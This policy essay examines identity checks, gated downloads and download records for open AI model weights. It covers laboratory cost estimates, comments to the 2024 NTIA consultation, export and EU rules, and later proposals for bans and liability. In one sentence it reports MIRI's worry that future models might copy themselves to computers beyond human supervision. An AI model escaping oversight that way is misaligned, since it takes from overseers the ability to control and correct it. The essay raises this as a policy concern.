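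Automated programs need permission every time they fetch a file. A laboratory may run a program that downloads a model each night and tests new code on it. The program uses one person's access token, so it stops working when that person leaves or the developer withdraws approval. Volunteers who want to run the same test need their own tokens. The laboratory can keep a local copy to avoid repeated downloads, but this may break a rule that every user must register separately.

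### Twelve researchers and eight models

Suppose a laboratory has 12 members who all need the same eight gated models, and each developer checks each person, making 96 applications. Each application takes 20 minutes, including reading the terms, and an hour of a researcher's time costs $50. The verification fee is $2, the upper end of Wybitul's estimate for standard services. As before, each check wrongly refuses 1% of honest people.

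One reusable credential would reduce the number of checks to 12. The members would still spend two minutes accepting the terms of each model.

| | Separate checks | Reusable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 96 | 12 |
| Members' time | 32 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Cost of that time | $1,600 | $360 |
| Verification fees | $192 | $24 |
| Total cost | $1,792 | $384 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful refusal | 62% | 11% |

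The cost is small for a well-funded laboratory, but it recurs whenever somebody joins. If four members leave each year, their replacements need 32 more checks. The developers also spend a total of 16 hours on this one laboratory's applications, at ten minutes each.

The last row overstates how much the reusable credential helps with refusals. With separate checks, the laboratory can expect 0.96 cases in which a person is denied a model. With the credential, it can expect 0.12 people to be rejected, but each loses access to all eight models, so the expected total is still 0.96. Refusals become rarer but much more serious, so the company issuing the credential needs a good appeals process.

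Sharing one identity check also affects tracing. An impostor who passes it appears in all eight records under the same false name, and a thief who steals a credential can use it with every developer that accepts it. If every developer sees the same credential number, they can warn each other about a suspected leaker, but anyone who combines their records also gets a full list of what each researcher downloaded. The issuer can prevent this by giving each developer a different number for the same person, but investigators then need the issuer's help to tell whether two developers are dealing with the same suspect.

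### Deadlines and appeals

Developers could promise to answer within five working days and have a different person hear any appeal. They could also say which requirement an applicant failed, which would help people like the applicant from Harbin. The US Supreme Court set similar conditions for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring a quick decision and prompt review by a court. A government that made identity checks compulsory might have to offer comparable protections.

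A developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to read the 50,000 applications in the earlier example within a week. A developer that can't hire that many must decide what to do with the unread applications when the deadline passes. If it approves them automatically, its record fills up with names that nobody checked, and dishonest applicants have a reason to apply on the busiest day. If it refuses them automatically, honest applicants are no better off than before.

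Explaining a rejection can also help impostors. Someone who learns that a reviewer couldn't find their employer's website can build one and apply again. The developer can limit this by naming the failed requirement without describing the check, and by keeping a record of failed attempts. That record might help an investigator, but it would also contain personal data about people who never received the model.

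## How identity checks appeared in policy consultations on open weights

In 2024, the US government asked the public how it should treat models with widely available weights, which gave anyone who favoured identity checks on recipients a chance to propose them. A developer can check who downloads its model voluntarily, but it may lose users to rivals that ask for less. A legal requirement could apply to all developers.

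President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. NTIA, the agency within the department that ran the consultation, published its questions in February 2024 and gave people 30 days to reply. It received 332 comments, according to its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Dual-use foundation models" are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

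### Five questions about access

In its request for comment, NTIA listed a lack of clear accountability among the possible causes of harm from open models. It did not ask whether developers should verify recipients' identities or keep download records, but commenters could propose either measure in response to five of its questions.

| Question | What NTIA asked | Where an identity check could come in |
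|---|---|---|
| 1c | Does a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 or 1 million entities, make weights "widely available"? | Counting entities requires knowing which downloads belong to the same one |
| 5d | Can anyone regain control of weights that are already widely available, at what cost and how reliably? | A record names the first recipients but doesn't recover their copies |
| 7a | What measures could reliably prevent wide availability or limit how people use the weights? | A gate can limit who gets the first copies |
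| 7e | What role should model hubs play, and who should set safety standards for the models they host? | The hub runs the gate and keeps the log |
| 7j | Should particular people or organisations have access, or be refused it? | A developer can apply such a rule only if it knows who is asking |

Question 7j came closest to addressing identity checks. Any respondent who listed people to exclude would also have needed a way to identify them.

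### What "widely available" means

A threshold of 10,000 entities is hard to apply because hubs count downloads. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, reported in *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that people had downloaded Google's Gemma models from Hugging Face over a million times in the previous month, and Meta's Llama models over 100 million times by December 2023. Neither figure shows how many people or companies had a copy. To enforce a threshold, somebody would have to link accounts to real entities. Otherwise, a single company with 20 accounts would count as 20 recipients.

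A developer could also meet a numerical limit without doing much to restrict access. It could stop at 9,999 recipients, and any one of them could then share the file on BitTorrent.

Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, rejected counting altogether. He suggested borrowing the US tax authority's rule for when a charity has made its documents "widely available". The charity must tell people that the documents exist and how to download them, provide them in a format that allows exact reproduction, and let anyone have them without a fee or special equipment. By analogy, a model on a public GitHub or Hugging Face page would be widely available even if nobody had downloaded it yet.

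Castro then applied this to gates, arguing that a gated model should count as widely available if the developer has set the hub to approve every request automatically. He didn't say the same of gates where a person reviews each request and admits only some applicants, which suggests that models behind those gates might not count. This distinction seems sensible, because under automatic approval anyone who requests access gets it.

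It is less clear how Castro would classify a model that anyone with a genuine passport can download. The developer would know each recipient's name but would refuse nobody because of who they were, so the model would probably remain widely available. If so, a developer couldn't avoid rules on widely available models just by adding an identity check. If a developer marked each recipient's copy differently, the condition about exact reproduction, taken literally, would exclude the model, because no recipient would get an exact copy of the original.

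GitHub (2024) also thought no single measure would work. It suggested looking at how many developers' projects depend on a model, how much people discuss and link to it, and whether popular applications include it. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with about 375 member companies, also did not give a number. Its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) recommends judging each model's risks and benefits, with the degree of openness as one factor among several.

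In its final report, NTIA defined an open model as one whose weights the developer has released openly to the public, by download or other means. It did not adopt a number.

### Hugging Face on breadth and scale

Hugging Face made the most detailed case for gated access, arguing that "wide availability" combines scale and breadth, which NTIA should separate. Scale is the number of people with access, which is large for a model used by a million customers of one company. Breadth is the variety of people with access, so a model that only 200 people can examine has breadth if they include hospital researchers, security testers and civil-rights groups.

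In this view, gating allows broad access but not large-scale access. An organisation, preferably an independent one, grants access for specific, well-justified research and development projects. The company cited as an example the access form for the text collection of BigScience, the research project that developed the multilingual model BLOOM.

Hugging Face wanted organisations with no ties to the developer to have access, since they are more likely to report problems that the developer would prefer to overlook. If the developer decides who gets access, it can refuse its critics, and an applicant rejected without reasons can't tell whether that has happened.

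Hugging Face wanted gates to bring in useful people who would otherwise have no access, while supporters of download records want accountability, a way to find people who have misused their access. The same form could serve both purposes, but it would need different questions for each, because a committee choosing research projects needs a good description of the project and evidence that the applicant can carry it out, while an investigator needs a true name and a log. Hugging Face didn't propose verifying applicants' identities or keeping records to trace leaks.

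The company had a commercial interest in recommending gates because it runs them, but it also described their limits. It told NTIA that people can share weights directly with one another or by torrent, without a hub, and that later warnings or removals then have to reach users some other way.

The model hub Hugging Face preferred to let developers choose how much access to allow, but it did require documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. It had also acted to limit the use of models such as GPT-4chan, whose training made it produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text. The documentation rule shows that a hub can impose requirements on popular models using only its download counter. The rule applies to the uploader, whom the hub can easily contact, and requires nothing of people who download the model.

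### Regaining control

When asked how to prevent wide availability, Hugging Face pointed to gates, some technical safeguards and licences that restrict use. Researchers who get a model through a gate may also have to sign an agreement not to share the weights. The company thought gated repositories struck a convenient balance between limiting release and giving legitimate researchers easy access.

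It also described a stricter alternative, the trusted research environment. The developer puts the files in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a server, instead of sending them to the researcher. The researcher logs in and has full access to the model's components there. The digital library HathiTrust has a similar system that lets scholars analyse books. The operator can close the researcher's session at any time, as a cloud company can, so it could still act after an identity check. Hugging Face warned that such environments take a lot of computing power and staff time, because somebody has to adapt each one to the research.

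The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that AI escapes human control, was much more worried about releasing weights in the first place. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) states that models at the time probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but that future ones might help people make biological weapons, attack infrastructure or, eventually, copy themselves to computers where nobody could supervise them. It argues that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm.

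MIRI could point only to early research on regaining control of a model after a release. One idea is a model that runs only on particular chips, so that a stolen file is useless to anyone without them. Another is the "self-destructing" model, which its developer trains to be hard to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. That training wouldn't help if the model could already do the dangerous task when it left the developer. Without such methods, MIRI thought there was probably no way to restrict weights once they were widely available.

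Neither method requires anyone's name. Both would also work against people who stole the weights or got them from a mirror, whom a download record would miss. In 2024, however, both methods were research projects, whereas a developer could have set up gated downloads in an afternoon.

MIRI also opposed distributing copies of weights, arguing that they are safer in a few well-protected places because every additional holder can share them and gives thieves another target. It cited the leaks of LLaMA and of Mistral's model. For research on powerful future models, it wanted the government to support limited access to their internals, designed to keep the full weights from leaking. Even with identity checks, each recipient would be an additional holder, and learning whose copy leaked would help little if the leak had already led to a pandemic.

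Other advocates of restriction also focused on preventing the release of weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends improving forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

### Two meanings of structured access

Several documents in the consultation used the term "structured access", which means giving different people different levels of access to a model. This can include gated downloads, but it also covers access without any download. In its report, NTIA gave the example of releasing the weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public, which would require somebody to check the researchers. A footnote in *Policy Approaches*, NTIA's chapter on the government's options, quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that the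 most common approach was to create flexible APIs, which let researchers and small businesses send requests to a hosted model without ever receiving a file.

If an identity check approves the wrong person, a provider can often revoke their access to an API, but it can't take back weights they have downloaded. A politician who supports "structured access" may therefore have agreed only to hosting, so that support alone doesn't show that they favor identity checks for downloads.

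SIIA came closer to supporting a check on recipients. Its list of ways to reduce risk included limits on who can access the weights, staged release, and restrictions on use. It gave licences and user restrictions as examples of access limits, but it didn't explain how a developer would know whether an applicant met them, and a licence doesn't establish who the applicant is.

### Marks and accountable pseudonyms

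Context Fund, a strong supporter of open models, combined several parts of the accountability proposal in its comment, *NTIA Open Weights Response*. According to the summary of the comment, it may be possible to mark weights separately for each use, to protect a particular deployment against people who redistribute the model. This resembles the proposal's per-recipient mark. Context Fund did not recommend making such marks a default or a legal requirement.

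Context Fund also wanted services to adopt biometrics or physical security keys, which are small devices that users plug in or tap to log in. These would be tied to anonymous accounts that build up a reputation, which would let a service recognise and block a returning spammer without learning their name. Context Fund meant this to protect services against spam and phishing, not to control downloads.

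A gate could still use the idea. A developer could refuse a later model to an account whose marked copy had leaked, though the police would have no name to pursue. This would suit a developer that wants leaks to have some consequence but doesn't want to store copies of passports. It would work only if people couldn't easily open a new account, which is presumably why the security key or biometric check is required.

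Context Fund argued that traceability and licensing together would deter most malicious users. Its summary refers to watermarks that make a model's outputs easier to trace. This seems optimistic for downloaded weights, since people who run a model themselves can often turn off the watermark.

### Who should not have access?

In answer to question 7j, Hugging Face said that research institutions should have access, especially those working in the public interest and outside commercial product development. It said they should also get computing power and other support, because weights are of little use to a university that can't afford to run them. The company didn't name anyone who should be refused access.

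Commenters disagreed about which malicious users would gain from open weights. GitHub argued that states could already build powerful models from scratch, noting that government-supported efforts in China and the United Arab Emirates had trained and published models with more than 100 billion parameters. It said other groups and individuals might not be able to, so an open model could make more difference to them. If GitHub was right, an identity check would mainly have to catch private people, most of whom have no public record of wrongdoing when they apply for access.

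Withers (2024), writing for the national security think tank CNAS in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, worried more about states. He argued that American export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models, but that the laboratories can get round this by downloading American ones. He suggested encouraging the spread of models level with or slightly ahead of China's, while discouraging the spread of the most advanced American models. He added that users of downloadable models are hard to constrain or monitor, and that many have legitimate reasons to prefer this.

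An identity check aimed at Chinese laboratories would have to establish who owns or controls each applicant, which a passport doesn't show. It would also have to cover every recipient who might pass the model on. A laboratory with a large budget could find one accomplice abroad more easily than most private criminals could.

The consumer group Public Knowledge wanted regulators to decide for each harm whether to target the developer, the company that deploys the model, or the malicious user (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). It warned that very stringent requirements could create new problems for privacy, free speech and innovation. In support, it quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones we dislike, and that the closest thing is a computer with spyware.

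The comparison fits monitoring a model after download better than it fits an identity check at download. A developer could put software on the recipient's computer that reports what the model does. This would be much more intrusive than a form, and a recipient who controls the computer could probably remove it. An identity check installs nothing on the computer, so it can't show what happens there. But targeting malicious users requires finding them. Garcia and colleagues turned to product liability instead, with legal protection for open models that pass testing and certification. Those rules apply to developers, who are much easier to find than malicious users.

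Castro's practical objection to any rule on sharing models was that some open projects have no central developer. If 40 volunteers in 12 countries build a model together, it is unclear which of them should check passports, pay for the checks and guard the records. A hub could do this for them if they used one. He also regarded weights as a kind of data and wanted the United States to oppose restrictions on moving them across borders.

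Other groups took positions in between. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group supported openness in its *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), while allowing control of access where safety and security require it. CDT opposed broad regulation based on speculative risks and observed that many developers already publish models under licences that forbid certain uses, so even people who call a model open often accept some conditions.

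None of the comments by Hugging Face, Castro, MIRI and SIIA explicitly proposes verifying the identity of everyone who downloads weights, or keeping a record for tracing leaks. These are only four of 332 comments, and somebody else may have proposed it. But the four range from strong support for open weights to deep concern about them, so the omission is informative. People who trusted open release saw little reason to burden recipients. MIRI feared irreversible harm, which a record of names can't undo. Identity checks appeal most to people who expect serious but limited harm, such as fraud, and who think the prospect of punishment would prevent some of it.

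### NTIA's decision to wait

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the weights of certain models, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. Among the possible restrictions, it listed "licensing requirements for firms granted access to weights". Of all its options, this was the closest to a check on recipients, because an agency has to know which firm it is licensing. NTIA didn't say what would happen to individuals, such as students or hobbyists.

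In its *Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights at the time or to rule out restricting them later. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the extra danger from an open model compared with closed models and existing technology such as search engines. Restricting weights immediately would also have made it harder to collect the missing evidence, because researchers would have had fewer models to study.

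The agency kept several restrictions in reserve in case the added risks of some future models substantially outweighed their added benefits. These restrictions differ in how much information about recipients they would require.

| Possible measure | Who could get the weights | Need to identify recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No public access, including through an API | Nobody outside the developer | None |
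| Public access to hosted models only | Nobody outside the developer | None for weights, though the host may check its customers |
| Staged release | A few people first, more later | Yes, until the final stage |
| Structured access to weights | Approved people or firms | Yes |
| Hubs offer restricted weights only in select instances | Depends on the rule | Probably |

For structured access, NTIA suggested that the government could write guidelines on which capabilities developers should make available, in what form "and to whom". The government could also order hubs to remove restricted weights or offer them only in certain cases. Together, these powers would be enough to make identity checks compulsory, although NTIA didn't describe such a check. NTIA thought existing laws such as the Export Administration Act might provide the authority, but it didn't go into the legal details. It also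 noted that free-speech law could limit government action.

The agency also stressed that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend on other countries. If one government requires checks and another doesn't, a developer can publish from the second country.

### The time available for a rule

NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce evidence strong enough to justify a restriction only after somebody has released a model with a dangerous ability. Identity checks at download can also come too late, because they can record only the people who download a model after the checks begin.

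NTIA proposed watching the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials could use that time to test the closed model, decide whether the ability was dangerous and write a rule.

MIRI estimated this gap at roughly two years. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which seemed comparable, 21 months later, in December 2023. Withers thought the gap might grow, because training costs were rising toward more than $1 billion, companies were publishing less about their methods, and good training data was running short. Hugging Face saw cost as less of a barrier, noting that Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive language model for $10 million.

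Suppose an open model catches up with a closed one after 12 months. If officials take three months to test the closed model and ten to write a rule, they finish a month too late. They could save time by preparing the rule in advance, with an identity check that starts automatically once a model passes a certain test. NTIA recommended something similar for risks in general, with indicators, thresholds and a set of possible responses ready for each risk. It found that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively.

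Download records could have contributed to the monitoring, since NTIA wanted to know how many people and organisations were using a model and listed hubs as a possible source of information. To understand how open models spread, a government needs only totals by country and type of organisation, which a hub could report without naming everyone who has a model.

### Biological models below the threshold

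Checking recipients is probably easiest to justify for models that specialise in biology. A protein-design model has fewer users than a chatbot, many of them work in laboratories that can vouch for them, and the feared harm is much worse than spam. NTIA recognised that limiting access to certain models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design and obtain.

Its main definition, that of a "dual-use foundation model", required tens of billions of parameters and would have missed many of these models. NTIA gave the example of Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins and had about 7 billion parameters. Some other biological design tools had only hundreds of millions. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability even among language models. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, too small for the definition, beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests.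 A compulsory identity check with a size threshold between the two would have applied to people downloading the Llama 2 model but not the more capable Llama 3 model.

NTIA advised the government to consider what a model can do and what kind of information it processes, as well as its size. Hugging Face similarly thought that specialised models should follow the practices of their own field. In medicine, that could mean a procedure like PhysioNet's, with references and a data agreement. In biology, a laboratory's safety certificate might be more useful than a passport check.

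The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much tools such as Evo would add to someone's ability to design a biological weapon. Without such an evaluation, nobody can say whether an identity check would protect against a large danger or merely delay biologists. NTIA also pointed out that if a model helps someone make a dangerous physical object, the government can restrict the materials. Suppliers of those materials see every order, including those from people who got the model through a mirror.

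### Cloud customers and exported weights

When NTIA was collecting comments, the Commerce Department had already proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Under that proposal, a foreigner would have had to give a name to rent an American server, but could still have downloaded an ungated American model without giving one. The cloud rule never took effect, which suggests that a rule written in the lead time NTIA expected might also take a long time.

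In January 2025, the department issued an export rule that covered model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, starting with those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

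The exemption could have discouraged developers from controlling who downloads their weights. American export law generally treats software as published only if the public can get it without restrictions on redistribution. A developer who verified every recipient and forbade redistribution might therefore have needed a licence, while one who posted the same file publicly would not have. A future rule could avoid this by giving developers who restrict access at least as much freedom as those who don't.

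### The European conditions for open source

The EU's AI Act frees developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model qualifies only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The Commission accepts reasonable security measures such as verifying users, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

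A developer can thus ask for a passport and keep its open-source status, but not if it also forbids redistribution. Without that ban, a leak would not be a breach. The developer could record who received the first copies, but those recipients would be free to publish them. An identity check designed to exclude particular nationalities would also put open-source status at risk, although the US government demanded that kind of check for Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026.

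The conflict matters less for the most powerful models. They don't get the exemption anyway, so their developers have less to lose by adding stricter terms. Such terms put more at risk for a small developer with a modest model, who usually also has less reason to verify who downloads it.

### Bans and liability in 2026

By 2026, the debate had moved towards stronger measures. MacCarthy wants the United States to ban open models that fail a safety review. He answers the objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while criminals downloaded the models abroad. He compares it to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that governments have banned guns despite that argument and people are safer as a result.

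A ban of this kind doesn't require anyone to learn who downloads a model. The government would deal with the developer, the hub and the cloud company, which are few and have known addresses. In July 2026, Beijing and Washington were reportedly considering export limits on Chinese models and liability for American companies that host them. Officials could also enforce these measures against companies without seeing lists of their users.

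Liability could still lead to identity checks indirectly. A hub facing a lawsuit over a dangerous model might remove it, or might start asking downloaders for identity documents to show a court that it had been careful. The hub would then decide what to collect and how long to keep it, unless the law specified this. Under the American rule on remote access to chips, a Chinese company may have to disclose its owners to rent hardware for a model, even if it downloaded the weights without giving a name.
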